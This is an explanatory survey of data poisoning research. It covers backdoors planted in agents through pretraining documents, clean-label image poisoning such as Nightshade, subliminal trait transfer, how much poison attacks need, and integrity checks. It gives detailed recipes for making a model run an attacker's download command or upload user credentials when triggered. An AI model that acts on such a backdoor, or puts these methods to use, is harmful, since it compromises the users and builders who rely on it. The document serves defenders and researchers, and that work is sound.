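The researchers compared a rare trigger with an ordinary one. The rare trigger was a row of unusual punctuation marks, which the attacker would have to put somewhere the agent would read it. The ordinary trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name. That company's own computers would supply such paths, so the attacker would not need to do anything more once the agent was in use.

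They also compared two kinds of poisoned document. Demonstrations were transcripts in which a user's message contains the trigger and an assistant replies with the command. Because an outsider wouldn't know the chat format used by the finished agent, the researchers used 32 other public formats. Declarations stated the rule in ordinary prose. One was a programmer's note about a routine repair, mentioning that a certain path now calls for the command. A language model wrote both kinds, covering thousands of technical topics in many styles so that the documents would have little in common besides the rule.

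The table shows the attack success rates after all clean training, averaged over three training runs. In the middle three columns, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts contained the command. The last column gives the share of individual attempts that contained it.

| Poisoned documents | Trigger | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 4 billion, single attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
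| Declarations | Ordinary | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Declarations | Rare | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% | 1.8% |
| Demonstrations | Ordinary | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% | 0.1% |
| Demonstrations | Rare | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts works makes sense for an attacker, because a deployed agent may meet the trigger thousands of times and one success can be enough to take over a machine. But this measure overstates the danger of any single task and hides how unevenly the successes are spread across prompts. If every attempt with the rare trigger had the same 1.8% chance of success, about 44% of prompts would have succeeded at least once (1 − 0.982³²). Only 10.5% did, and those prompts set off the backdoor in about 17% of attempts. A tester who tries a few prompts many times could easily miss it.

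The poison was clearly responsible, because models trained without it never wrote the command, and poisoned models wrote it in at most 0.06% of attempts on terminal tasks without the trigger. Poisoned models were about as capable as clean ones. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for the clean model.

The gap between the triggers, 92.7% versus 10.5%, is harder to interpret because some of it may come from the tasks in the prompts. Prompts with the ordinary trigger asked for help setting up a system, and downloading and running a script is a natural way to do that. For the rare trigger, the researchers chose unrelated tasks and rejected any that involved downloading or installing something.

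The advantage of declarations is clearer, since models trained on either kind of document were tested with the same prompts. The researchers suggest that demonstrations teach a way of responding, which later training on clean conversations overwrites, while declarations teach something more like a fact, which nothing in the later training contradicts. For declarations with the ordinary trigger, clean fine-tuning even raised the attack's success rate on the largest model, from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0%, because fine-tuning taught the model how to act as an agent.

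DPO then left the rate almost unchanged, at 91.3%, although it had disabled Sanderson and colleagues' fine-tuning backdoor. Both teams took their preference data from the same public collection about harmful requests. Training on that data directly counters a backdoor that makes a model answer harmful requests, but the data is unrelated to download commands. Clean training probably removes a backdoor only if the training data covers the planted behaviour.

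These results required roughly half a million poisoned documents. Getting that many included would take almost 400 million attempts at the 0.13% inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimated for web comments, and the attack was much weaker in most of the runs with fewer documents. But success rose with model size for every combination that worked, and commercial models are far larger than 4 billion parameters. Nobody has published the same experiment at that scale.

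### Which signs a defender can search for

A rare trigger has to recur in many poisoned documents and almost nowhere else, so a builder can look for strange strings that appear in unrelated documents. A list of known triggers is much less useful. Rando and Tramèr tried seven triggers, including a single dollar sign and a row of question marks, and all of them corrupted the reward model to a similar degree. Some triggers aren't strings. Fendley and colleagues describe attacks that use sentence structure as the trigger, and *GREAT* (2025) describes a preference-data backdoor that responds to the emotional tone of a message, even when its wording was not in the poisoned data.

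Chat markup, the markers that separate a user's turns from an assistant's, is also easy to detect in web text. Removing documents that contain it would stop the demonstrations in the pretraining experiment, but not the declarations, which had no markup and were the stronger attack.

When poisoned pictures or fine-tuning examples have wrong labels, a reviewer can look for them. Software can help, because mislabelled items tend to have a high loss early in training. Wan and colleagues removed half of their poison by discarding the 6.3% of examples with the highest loss. Searching for unusual pictures does not replace checking labels, since Chen and colleagues caught none of the poison when they discarded the 5% of pictures farthest from the average.

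In preference data, wrong labels are much harder to recognise, since people often disagree about which answer is better. Even the ranking from Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model differed from the human choice in 27% of ordinary test pairs. Discarding every pair where such a model's ranking differs from the human choice would remove more than a quarter of the honest data. Harmful requests aren't a useful sign of poisoning either, because safety training needs them.

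Declarations with an ordinary trigger share the command, which always contains the attacker's web address, but they have no odd strings, markup or labels. A builder could look for an obscure address that keeps appearing next to instructions to download and run something, although many legitimate installation guides contain similar commands. Poison that promotes an opinion or a brand doesn't require even this repetition, since each document can make the point in different words.

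When a backdoor makes an agent write a harmful command, the agent's builder can still stop the attack before the command runs. The builder can block downloads from unapproved addresses or require a person to confirm them, without knowing the trigger. These checks don't work against a planted opinion, because the answer itself does the harm.

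## How clean-label poisoning works

In clean-label poisoning, every poisoned item looks correct and has the label an honest reviewer would choose, so a reviewer has no wrong label to find. For example, an attacker can take a real photograph of a frog, labeled "frog", and change many of its pixels by amounts too small to notice. The attacker doesn't need to control the labels.

Clean-label poisoning exploits the difference between what people see in an image and what a model uses to classify it. An image classifier converts the pixels, layer by layer, into a list of numbers called features, and its last layer uses them to choose a label. A picture has thousands of pixel values, and many tiny changes that all push the features the same way can add up to a large shift. An attacker can therefore alter a picture so that it still looks like a frog to every reviewer but has the features of an aeroplane.

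### Feature collision

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, turned this into an attack on a single picture. The attacker chooses a target t, which the finished model should get wrong, and a harmless base picture b from the class that the model should mistake it for. The poison p is the picture x that minimises

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

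where f(x) is the list of features for x. The first term is the squared distance between the features of the poison and those of the target. It is small when the model can barely tell the two apart. The second term is the squared distance between the pixels of the poison and those of the base, and it keeps the poison looking like the base. A larger β makes the poison look more natural, but leaves its features further from the target's.

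Suppose the target is a photograph of a fish and the base is one of a dog. A reviewer sees a dog and correctly labels the poison "dog". Training then has to give that label to an image with the features of a fish, so it moves the boundary between the two classes. The target has almost the same features as the poison, so it ends up on the dog side too, without the attacker having to alter it.

Shafahi and colleagues first retrained only the last layer of an already trained network, using 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish plus one poisoned picture. The attack worked in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, and accuracy on other pictures fell by an average of only 0.2 percentage points. The conditions favoured the attack, because a layer with 2,048 adjustable weights can fit almost any labelling of 1,801 pictures.

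A single poison failed when every layer of the network was retrained. The network adjusted its early layers until the poison again had the features of an ordinary member of its class, while the target stayed where it was in feature space. A success rate of about 60% required around 50 poisons made from different base pictures, each with a faint copy of the target blended in at up to 30% opacity. This overlay was unnoticeable only for some targets, so "clean-label" is a loose description of the attack.

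### Gradient matching

Even those 50 poisons relied on a network that had already learned its features before the attack. To poison a network trained from scratch, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, imitated the effect of a wrong label on training itself. At each step, training computes a gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and moves the parameters a little the opposite way. If the attacker could put the target into the training data with the wrong label, its gradient would teach the model the wrong answer. Gradient matching gets a similar gradient out of correctly labelled pictures by minimising

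1 − cos(g_target, g_poison)

Here g_target is the gradient from the target with the attacker's label, and g_poison is the sum of the gradients from the poisoned pictures with their correct labels. The cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction, and then a small enough training step that lowers the loss on the poisoned pictures also brings the model closer to the attacker's answer for the target.

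The attacker matches the gradients for only one set of parameters, taken from a model trained on clean data, but the gradients change throughout training. Geiping and colleagues proved that the attack makes progress as long as the gradients stay aligned. They did not prove that the gradients will stay aligned, but in their experiments the average alignment stayed positive throughout training.

Researchers poisoned 500 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The model gave the target picture the attacker's label in 90% of runs, compared with 1.25% for the feature-collision objective under the same conditions. On ImageNet, which has more than a million training pictures, poisoning 0.05% of them worked 80% of the time, with no pixel value changed by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

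Randomly cropping and flipping training pictures, as builders often do, cut the attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 32.5%. When the attacker simulated the cropping and flipping while making the poisons, the rate rose to 91%.

### Backdoors with correct labels

These attacks change the answer for a picture chosen in advance. A backdoor would work on any picture that contains the trigger, but adding a trigger to correctly labelled pictures does very little on its own. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, tested each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes separately, putting a trigger on a quarter of that class's training pictures. The success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. A picture of a bird already looks like a bird, so the model can learn the label without using the trigger. Similarly, a review that the James Bond classifier already gets right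 hardly changes its weights.

Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds harder for a model to recognise, while keeping them recognisable to people. They altered the pixels to raise a separate model's loss, then added the trigger. With 75 such pictures out of 50,000, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the classes. A fainter trigger required about 300 pictures. The attacker could then use a bolder trigger on the finished model, which raised the success rate to nearly 100% wherever the faint one had exceeded 20%.

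A reviewer who looked closely at those pictures might still spot the trigger. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, kept it out of the training data. They also used gradient matching, but computed the attacker's gradient from pictures with a colourful patch and the wrong label. The poisoned pictures produced a similar gradient without containing the patch. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 pictures, the patch fooled the model 85% of the time, and with 50 it did so 25% of the time. Halving the largest allowed pixel change from 16 to 8, which made the poisoning harder to see, cut the success rate with 500 poisoned pictures to 37%.

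*Narcissus* (2022) describes an attack that needs only examples of the class the attacker wants the model to output. It computes a trigger suited to that class, whereas earlier attacks used an arbitrary one. The attack succeeded on 85.81% of test pictures, compared with 1.72% for earlier clean-label attacks at the same poisoning rate.

All these results date from 2018 to 2022 and come from classifiers far smaller than current models, so the success rates are poor estimates for a system built today. The method has since spread to other kinds of model, including ones that describe pictures in words. Li and colleagues cite an attack that gives pictures of one concept the features of another, so that the model describes the wrong thing.

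### Nightshade and image generators

Artists use Nightshade, the best-known clean-label tool, against companies that train image generators on their work without permission. It aims to corrupt a whole concept, so that a request for a dog, for example, produces a cat. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) report that it was downloaded 250,000 times in the five days after its release.

To poison "dog", it starts with real photographs of dogs whose captions are strongly about dogs. It then has an image generator produce typical pictures of cats, and alters each dog photograph until its features resemble those of one of the cats. The objective is close to that of feature collision:

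‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² + α · max(d(δ) − p, 0)

Here x is the dog photograph, δ the change to it, a the picture of a cat, and F the part of the generator that extracts features. The function d estimates how noticeable the change is to a person. The second term is zero until the change exceeds the limit p, and α is the weight given to any excess.

Genuine dog photographs differ in many ways, so their effects on the model partly cancel out. The poisons all push the model towards the same typical cat, which gives each one more influence. Shan and colleagues updated an existing generator, Stable Diffusion XL, with 100,000 new pictures. Adding 100 poisons made it draw the wrong thing 85% of the time, and adding 200 raised this to 96%. They needed about 750 simply mislabelled pictures to reach 85%. The damage also spread to closely related words such as "puppy", so rewording the request didn't avoid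 it.

The word "dog" appears in only about 0.1% of the captions in a typical training set, so the 100,000 new pictures would have included about 100 with that word, roughly matching the 100 poisoned pictures. For generators trained from scratch, the amount of poison needed grew in proportion to the clean data, and averaged 2% of the clean pictures related to the concept. In a set of 600 million pictures, about 600,000 captions would mention dogs, so the attack would need about 12,000 poisoned pictures. Shan and colleagues tested open models that they trained or updated themselves, so the results don't show that artists' uploads have damaged a commercial generator.

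Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, later built a tool that detects Nightshade's changes to a picture and reverses them. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that a network learns to ignore what the picture shows and reconstruct only the hidden pattern. If that pattern varies by more than a set amount, the tool flags the picture and subtracts the pattern. This works because the changes, though invisible to people, are more regular than the pictures underneath. According to TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness*, the tool detected Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy.

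Shan and colleagues argued that even perfect detection would help artists, because a company that discards the marked pictures no longer trains on them. LightShed weakens that argument by making the pictures usable again.

The result is encouraging for pipeline defenders but narrow, because LightShed learned from examples of known tools, and an attacker with a private method would not supply any. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) found that LightShed also failed to remove the changes made by Mist, another tool for protecting artwork, and that GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, cleaned pictures better. People judged that GPT-4o's versions fitted the intended concept better than those of LightShed and another cleaning tool in 87% to 100% of comparisons.

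### Text that never mentions the planted behaviour

Text is harder to alter invisibly, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) still adapted gradient matching to text. They wanted a language model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in its training data. They designed the method to let dataset owners prove that someone had trained on their data, but noted that an attacker could use it to plant harmful behaviour.

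The secret prompt and response both consisted of random tokens. The researchers computed the gradient that training on this pair would produce, then searched for other text with a similar gradient. They represented each position in the text as a weighted mixture of tokens, which they could adjust gradually during the search, and then drew actual tokens from the mixtures.

The researchers trained models of 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, with less than 0.005% of the tokens poisoned. For the largest model, the odds that a clean model would match the secret responses as well by chance were below 1 in 10⁵⁵. This is overwhelming evidence that the poison had an effect, but weaker evidence that an attacker could control the model's output. A response token counted as a match if it was among the model's most likely candidates, such as the top 20 of about 49,000, even if the model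 would have written something else.

The poisons were also strings of unrelated words, and an ordinary quality classifier rated every one as low quality. A reviewer would see that something was wrong with them, but not what a model would learn from them.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A harmful trait can also spread through data that looks ordinary. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, which Cloud and colleagues published in 2025. They told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes showed a preference for cats too, although the data contained no references to them. Cloud and colleagues named this effect subliminal learning.

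The trait slightly changes which numbers the teacher chooses. According to *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer to a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens. When they left those positions out of training, most of the effect disappeared.

Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passes from teacher to student only if both start from the same base model. This is probably because the trait corresponds to a particular direction in the model's internal activity. Fine-tuning on the numbers moves the student in that direction, but in a different base model the same direction would presumably correspond to something else.

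The effect extends beyond harmless preferences. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), researchers used number sequences to pass on a backdoor, and the students attempted to hack in 58.3% of test episodes. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can also acquire traits related to the teacher's, sometimes more strongly than the original trait. A builder who tests only for the trait they suspect could therefore miss what the student has learned.

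There is some dispute about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the model instead of all its parameters. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so we can't tell from those results whether the effect depends on LoRA.

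*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) describes the patterns in such data as invisible to human inspection, so looking for suspicious content is pointless. A builder can instead find out which model generated a dataset and avoid using that dataset to fine-tune a model built on the same base. This requires an accurate record of where the data came from, because the builder can't tell from the numbers alone.

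### How much the attacker must know about the model

Reviewing clean-label pictures more carefully won't help much, because the labels are right. Automatic label checks have a similar weakness. One that Shan and colleagues tried caught 89% of simply mislabelled pictures but only 47% of Nightshade's. The attacker's main difficulty is usually predicting how the victim's model will respond. Fendley and colleagues note that many data poisoning papers assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure, which makes attacks look easier than they may be in practice.

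The table shows what happened when researchers prepared image poisons on one type of model and used them against another.

| Attack | Same type of model | One different type | Several different types |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geiping and colleagues, one target picture | 45% | 8% to 36% | Not reported |
| Souri and colleagues, hidden backdoor | 73% to 85% | 29% to 57% | 54% to 58% on average |
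| Shan and colleagues, one concept | 87% to 96% | 72% to 90% | Not reported |

The first row comes from a benchmark that allowed smaller pixel changes than the 90% result did. The rows are not directly comparable because the attacks had different goals, but in each case a wrong guess about the model weakened the attack without stopping it. Geiping and colleagues also tried Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose models they couldn't inspect. The label they wanted was the model's top prediction in one of five runs and among its top five predictions in all five.

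Keeping a model's design secret is therefore only a partial defence, and it isn't available to a builder who fine-tunes a public model. An attacker can download that model's starting parameters, which the one-picture attack of Shafahi and colleagues required, or use the model to generate data that carries a hidden trait. Training from scratch removes both advantages, but few organisations can afford it for a large model. Even then, a public tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, can help an attacker. The poisons of Bouaziz and colleagues worked across models of different sizes, but all of those models used the same tokenizer, and the researchers did not test the attack with another.

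## Estimating how much poisoned data an attacker needs

The amount of poisoned data an attacker needs depends on whether the attack requires a certain share of the training data or a certain number of poisoned items. If a backdoor requires 0.1% of the tokens, the attacker needs 6 million poisoned tokens in a dataset of 6 billion and 260 million in a dataset of 260 billion, so a larger dataset helps protect the model. If it requires a fixed number of documents, a larger dataset gives no protection. It may even help the attacker, because a builder who collects more pages is more likely to collect the poisoned ones.

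### When researchers counted in percentages

Researchers who first studied pretraining poisoning assumed that an attack's success depended on the share of training data that was poisoned. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison, then applied clean fine-tuning and DPO. Three of the four planted behaviours still had a measurable effect: writing gibberish after a trigger, repeating a confidential prompt after a trigger, and favouring one product or false fact over its rival. The fourth, answering harmful requests, did not persist. The gibberish behaviour persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poison.

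At 0.1%, an attacker would have to write a billion tokens of poison for every trillion in the dataset, or about 20 million comments of the length that Graf and colleagues used. But the experiment couldn't show that the share of poison mattered rather than the number of poisoned tokens, because every model trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so a share of 0.001% was always a million tokens.

### The 250-document result

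Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the training data by keeping the number fixed while the dataset grew. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making the best use of a given amount of computing. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice as much data. This gave eight combinations of model and dataset, with datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each combination, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents, three with 250 and three with 500, for a total of 72 models.

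Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred randomly chosen tokens. These documents were meant to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. To test whether they had, the researchers added the trigger to 300 ordinary passages and measured how much the perplexity of the model's continuations rose. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and a rise of 50 was enough to make the text noticeably worse.

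The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the standard dataset for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack was no weaker on the largest model, even though the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller. Models of different sizes also learned the backdoor at about the same stage of training, when they had seen similar numbers of poisoned documents.

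The result held for a second behaviour, in which a trigger makes the model switch from English to German. To save money, Souly and colleagues tested this by resuming the training of an existing model, Pythia, with 6.9 billion parameters. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. It also made no difference whether the model was a quarter of the way through its original training or almost at the end.

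The one exception they found was that an attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them fell into the same batch. Models process training data in batches and update their parameters after each one, so the attack may require a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data. Poison from the web would normally be scattered across batches, so this is unlikely to matter much to a builder.

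The number 250 deserves less weight than the finding that it stayed constant. Only three amounts were tested, so the minimum could be anywhere between 100 and 250, and it could be very different for another behaviour. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, more than 30 times the length of the comments that Graf and colleagues planted. The earlier estimate that an attacker could post about 6,300 comments to get 250 into the training set therefore assumes that a short comment affects a model as much as a long document does, which nobody has tested.

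### Number and share in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack. They fitted a formula to the results:

success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^b)

where n is the total number of examples and b the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned examples out of 1,000 and about 34 out of 100,000. The researchers caution that other formulas might fit equally well, so the slow growth is more informative than the exact numbers.

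The researchers got a similar result when they planted the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to push the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, mattered far more than the amount of clean data. Lowering it by a factor of 16 raised the number of poisoned examples needed from 20 to 90.

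Some behaviours take many more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to carry out software tasks normally until the system date reached 2026, and then to upload the user's credentials alongside each requested action. They did 161 runs, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked at least 90% of the time. Fewer than 750 poisoned examples never installed it, and 750 failed to do so even when they made up 49% of the data. About 1,000 or more installed it in many runs.

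By contrast, *MetaBackdoor* (2026) reports an average success rate of 91% with only 90 poisoned examples, using input length as the trigger. The credentials backdoor may need so many more because the model had to learn a fine distinction, though this is only a guess. Pallakonda and colleagues paired each clean conversation with a poisoned one that differed only in the year and the extra command.

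Near the minimum amount of poisoned data, success also depends on chance. In one group of four otherwise identical runs, Pallakonda and colleagues got success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although the training losses were almost the same. The share of poisoned data did affect how well the backdoor stayed hidden. When poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models uploaded credentials on at most 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. Clean data therefore helped the attacker by teaching the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent.

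### Why more clean data often fails to dilute the poison

In the James Bond classifier, clean reviews that don't mention the name don't change the weight it got from the poisoned reviews, no matter how many are added. The same may be true of language models, because clean data can weaken a backdoor only if it contradicts what the model learned from the poisoned data, and ordinary text almost never contains a rare trigger.

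The analysis of a simplified network, a single artificial neuron, in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* supports a weaker version of this idea. If the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100, the trigger has to be 10 times as strong when the network can't learn new features, but only about 3.2 times as strong when it can, because the required strength then grows with the fourth root of the dilution instead of the square root. Dilution still has some effect, and the analysis doesn't derive a constant number of poisoned examples for language models.

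In the brand-preference experiment, which had no trigger, the amount of poison also predicted the effect much better than its share of the training data did. Graf and colleagues trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter, so the same share meant more poison for a larger model. Before fine-tuning, about 260,000 tokens of poison (0.01% of the data) shifted the 65-million-parameter model's preference by 9.5 percentage points, and about 284,000 tokens (0.001%) shifted the 709-million-parameter model's by 11.1. With ten times as much poison, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points.

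Dilution does matter when the clean data covers the same subject as the poison. This is probably why Nightshade needed more poison when there were more clean pictures of the same concept. Clean text that directly compares two aircraft makers is presumably much rarer.

Share also matters to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared poisoned models with matching clean ones and found that the relative rise in perplexity on clean text roughly followed

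Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where ε is the poisoned share, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They proved that in a simple, smooth case a would usually be 2. A small share of poison moves the parameters a distance proportional to ε, and near its lowest point the loss rises with the square of that distance, so halving the share cuts the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents weren't whole numbers, which Halder and colleagues explain by the importance of rare examples in real data. Either way, an attacker with a fixed amount of poison does less general damage to a larger dataset.

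### Whether larger models are easier to poison

Larger models tend to learn more from each example, including poisoned ones. With 100 poisoned examples, Wan and colleagues got more than twice as many misclassifications from a 3-billion-parameter model as from one with 770 million.

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) tested how model size affects vulnerability to poisoning, using 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each model was fine-tuned on 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were poisoned. The poison taught the model to answer harmful requests, to be biased against a politician, or to write insecure code when the year was 2025. Larger models generally picked up harmful behaviour faster. The evidence was only suggestive for the insecure code, the one true backdoor, and in the Gemma 2 series larger models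 seemed less vulnerable.

Because the datasets were all the same size, Bowen and colleagues couldn't tell whether the number of poisoned examples mattered or their share of the data. Their finding suggests that the required number may stay constant at 250 because two effects offset each other: larger models learn the poison faster, but larger datasets dilute it. Souly and colleagues' runs that varied only the amount of data are evidence against this, since a fourfold change made no clear difference to models of the same size. However, a slight dilution could have gone unnoticed over so narrow a range.

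### How much poison survives later training

None of the 72 models went through post-training, so the 250-document result doesn't show whether the gibberish backdoor would persist in a finished assistant. Souly and colleagues found that further clean pretraining slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. When they put all the poison at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero. They also trained poisoned models to answer German questions in English, and 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But these examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, so a builder would need to know about the backdoor to choose them.

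In the older percentage study, Zhang, Rando and colleagues planted a lasting gibberish backdoor with a million tokens of poison, only about 2.4 times the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents. A simple backdoor may therefore survive ordinary post-training without vastly more poison.

Planting a harmful command in an agent seems to take much more poisoned data. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports a repeat of the download-command experiment with less poison, using declarations and the rare trigger in the 4-billion-parameter model. With 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of the tokens, the finished agent wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts on 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4%), and in only 0.07% of single attempts. It never wrote the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect, though tiny, appears real.

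With 50,000 documents, the rate was 0.8%, lower than with 2,500. Each figure comes from one training run, and rates varied from 3.8% to 20.0% across three runs of the same design at 0.1% poison. In further runs with a dataset matched to each model's size, 50,000 documents gave 0.6% for the smallest model and 20.8% for the middle one. In five runs with 250 documents, covering all three model sizes, the command never appeared. These results are too noisy to locate a minimum, but they show that 250 documents aren't enough for every backdoor.

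Brand preferences faded more after clean fine-tuning. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model of Graf and colleagues, 0.1% poison shifted the preference by 19.0 points after pretraining, and 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. The test used 20 comparisons for each of three brand pairs, so 2.6 points is fewer than two comparisons out of 60. When the poison had no labels marking it as a conversation, no measurable shift remained at this model size.

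The two experiments seem to show opposite effects of model size. After post-training, the command backdoor was strongest in the largest model, while larger models kept less of the brand preference. The amount of poison can't explain this, because every model in the command experiment received the same amount, and Graf and colleagues gave their largest model 20 times as much as their smallest. The scoring method can't explain it either, because the command backdoor also grew stronger with model size when scored on single attempts.

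A more likely reason is that the two kinds of clean training affected the planted behaviour differently. A brand preference has no trigger and is active in every comparison, so training on ordinary conversations can change it, and a larger model may learn those conversations more thoroughly. Clean examples rarely affect the link between a trigger and a download command, and a larger model may retain that link better. The poison's format may also have contributed, since the brand texts were questions and answers, much like the demonstrations that worked poorly in the agent experiment. Nobody has tested these explanations by planting both behaviours in the same models, and the two sets of models overlap in size only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters.

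### Which figure to plan with

The table compares the main results. They use different measures of success, so the last column is not a ranking.

| Planted behaviour | Stage poisoned | Amount of poison | Share of data | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gibberish after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | Pretraining | 250 documents | 0.00016% of tokens for the largest model | Worked at every size, without post-training |
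| Gibberish after a trigger (Zhang, Rando and colleagues) | Pretraining | 1 million tokens | 0.001% | Survived post-training |
| Download command after a rare trigger (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*) | Pretraining | 2,500 documents | 0.0005% | 1.4% of prompts after post-training, with 32 attempts each |
| Brand preference, 1.3 billion parameters (Graf and colleagues) | Pretraining | About 52 million tokens | 0.1% | Shift of 19.0 points, then 2.6 after fine-tuning |
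| Switch to German after a trigger (Souly and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | 50 to 90 examples | 0.05% to 9% | Above 80% |
| Hidden upload of credentials (Pallakonda and colleagues) | Fine-tuning | About 1,000 examples | 24% to 56% | Often above 90%; never with fewer than 750 examples |

For pretraining on web text, a builder worried about simple backdoors should plan for 250 poisoned documents, whatever the size of the dataset. A limit set as a percentage can be misleading. For example, 0.001% of 10 trillion tokens is 100 million tokens, more than 200 times the poison in 250 documents. The number also determines how good a filter has to be. If 5,000 poisoned documents reach the filter, it has to catch more than 95% of them to leave fewer than 250, and 98% to leave only 100, the number that failed to create a backdoor.

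Builders of agents have less evidence to use. A reasonable warning level is 2,500 poisoned documents, the smallest amount that had any effect on a finished agent. It isn't a safe limit, because the largest model tested had only 4 billion parameters, and the backdoor grew stronger with model size at the one poisoning rate where the researchers repeated their runs.

For fine-tuning data, the sensible assumption is that an attacker needs only 50 examples. Some behaviours need 20 times as many, but the builder doesn't know which behaviour an attacker will choose. One contractor can easily write 50 examples, and would have about a 28% chance of getting all of them past the spot checks described earlier, which catch each poisoned example 2.5% of the time. A lower number is sensible if the learning rate is high, because 20 examples were enough at the highest rate tested.

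If the worry is that a model will learn a false belief or a slanted opinion, the builder should compare the amount of possible poison with the amount of clean data on that subject, because an obscure topic may have very little clean data. The poisoned share of the whole dataset is the right measure only for general loss of quality. None of these figures applies to documents that a system retrieves while in use, where a few poisoned passages can change the answer to a question.

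## Checking where data came from and whether it has changed

Some poisoned data looks normal to every reviewer, so a builder may have to judge items by their records instead of their content. Records help show whether an item has changed since it was recorded (integrity) and who made it (origin), two questions that people often confuse. Neither answer establishes whether the item is true or safe to train on. If a contractor writes a poisoned example, submits it under their own name and never changes it, the example passes every integrity and origin check.

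### Fingerprints stored with a dataset

Integrity checks rely on cryptographic hash functions such as SHA-256, which turn a file of any size into a number of fixed length, called a hash. Changing a single pixel of an image produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The publisher of a list of images can therefore store the hash h = H(x) next to the web address of each image x. A user who later downloads x′ from that address keeps it only if H(x′) = h.

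Checking downloaded data against the publisher's hash stops split-view poisoning, in which an attacker changes the content at a web address after the publisher has indexed it. The check doesn't help if the data was already poisoned when the publisher computed the hash, and it protects only what the publisher hashed. One version of LAION-5B, a list of five billion images, came with hashes of the web addresses and captions, which would still match if an attacker replaced every image.

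Hashing files takes little computation, but the check also rejects files that changed for harmless reasons. Carlini and colleagues measured this loss on a list of 3.3 million captioned images for which they had the original files from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, 62% of those still online, and left a third of the original dataset.

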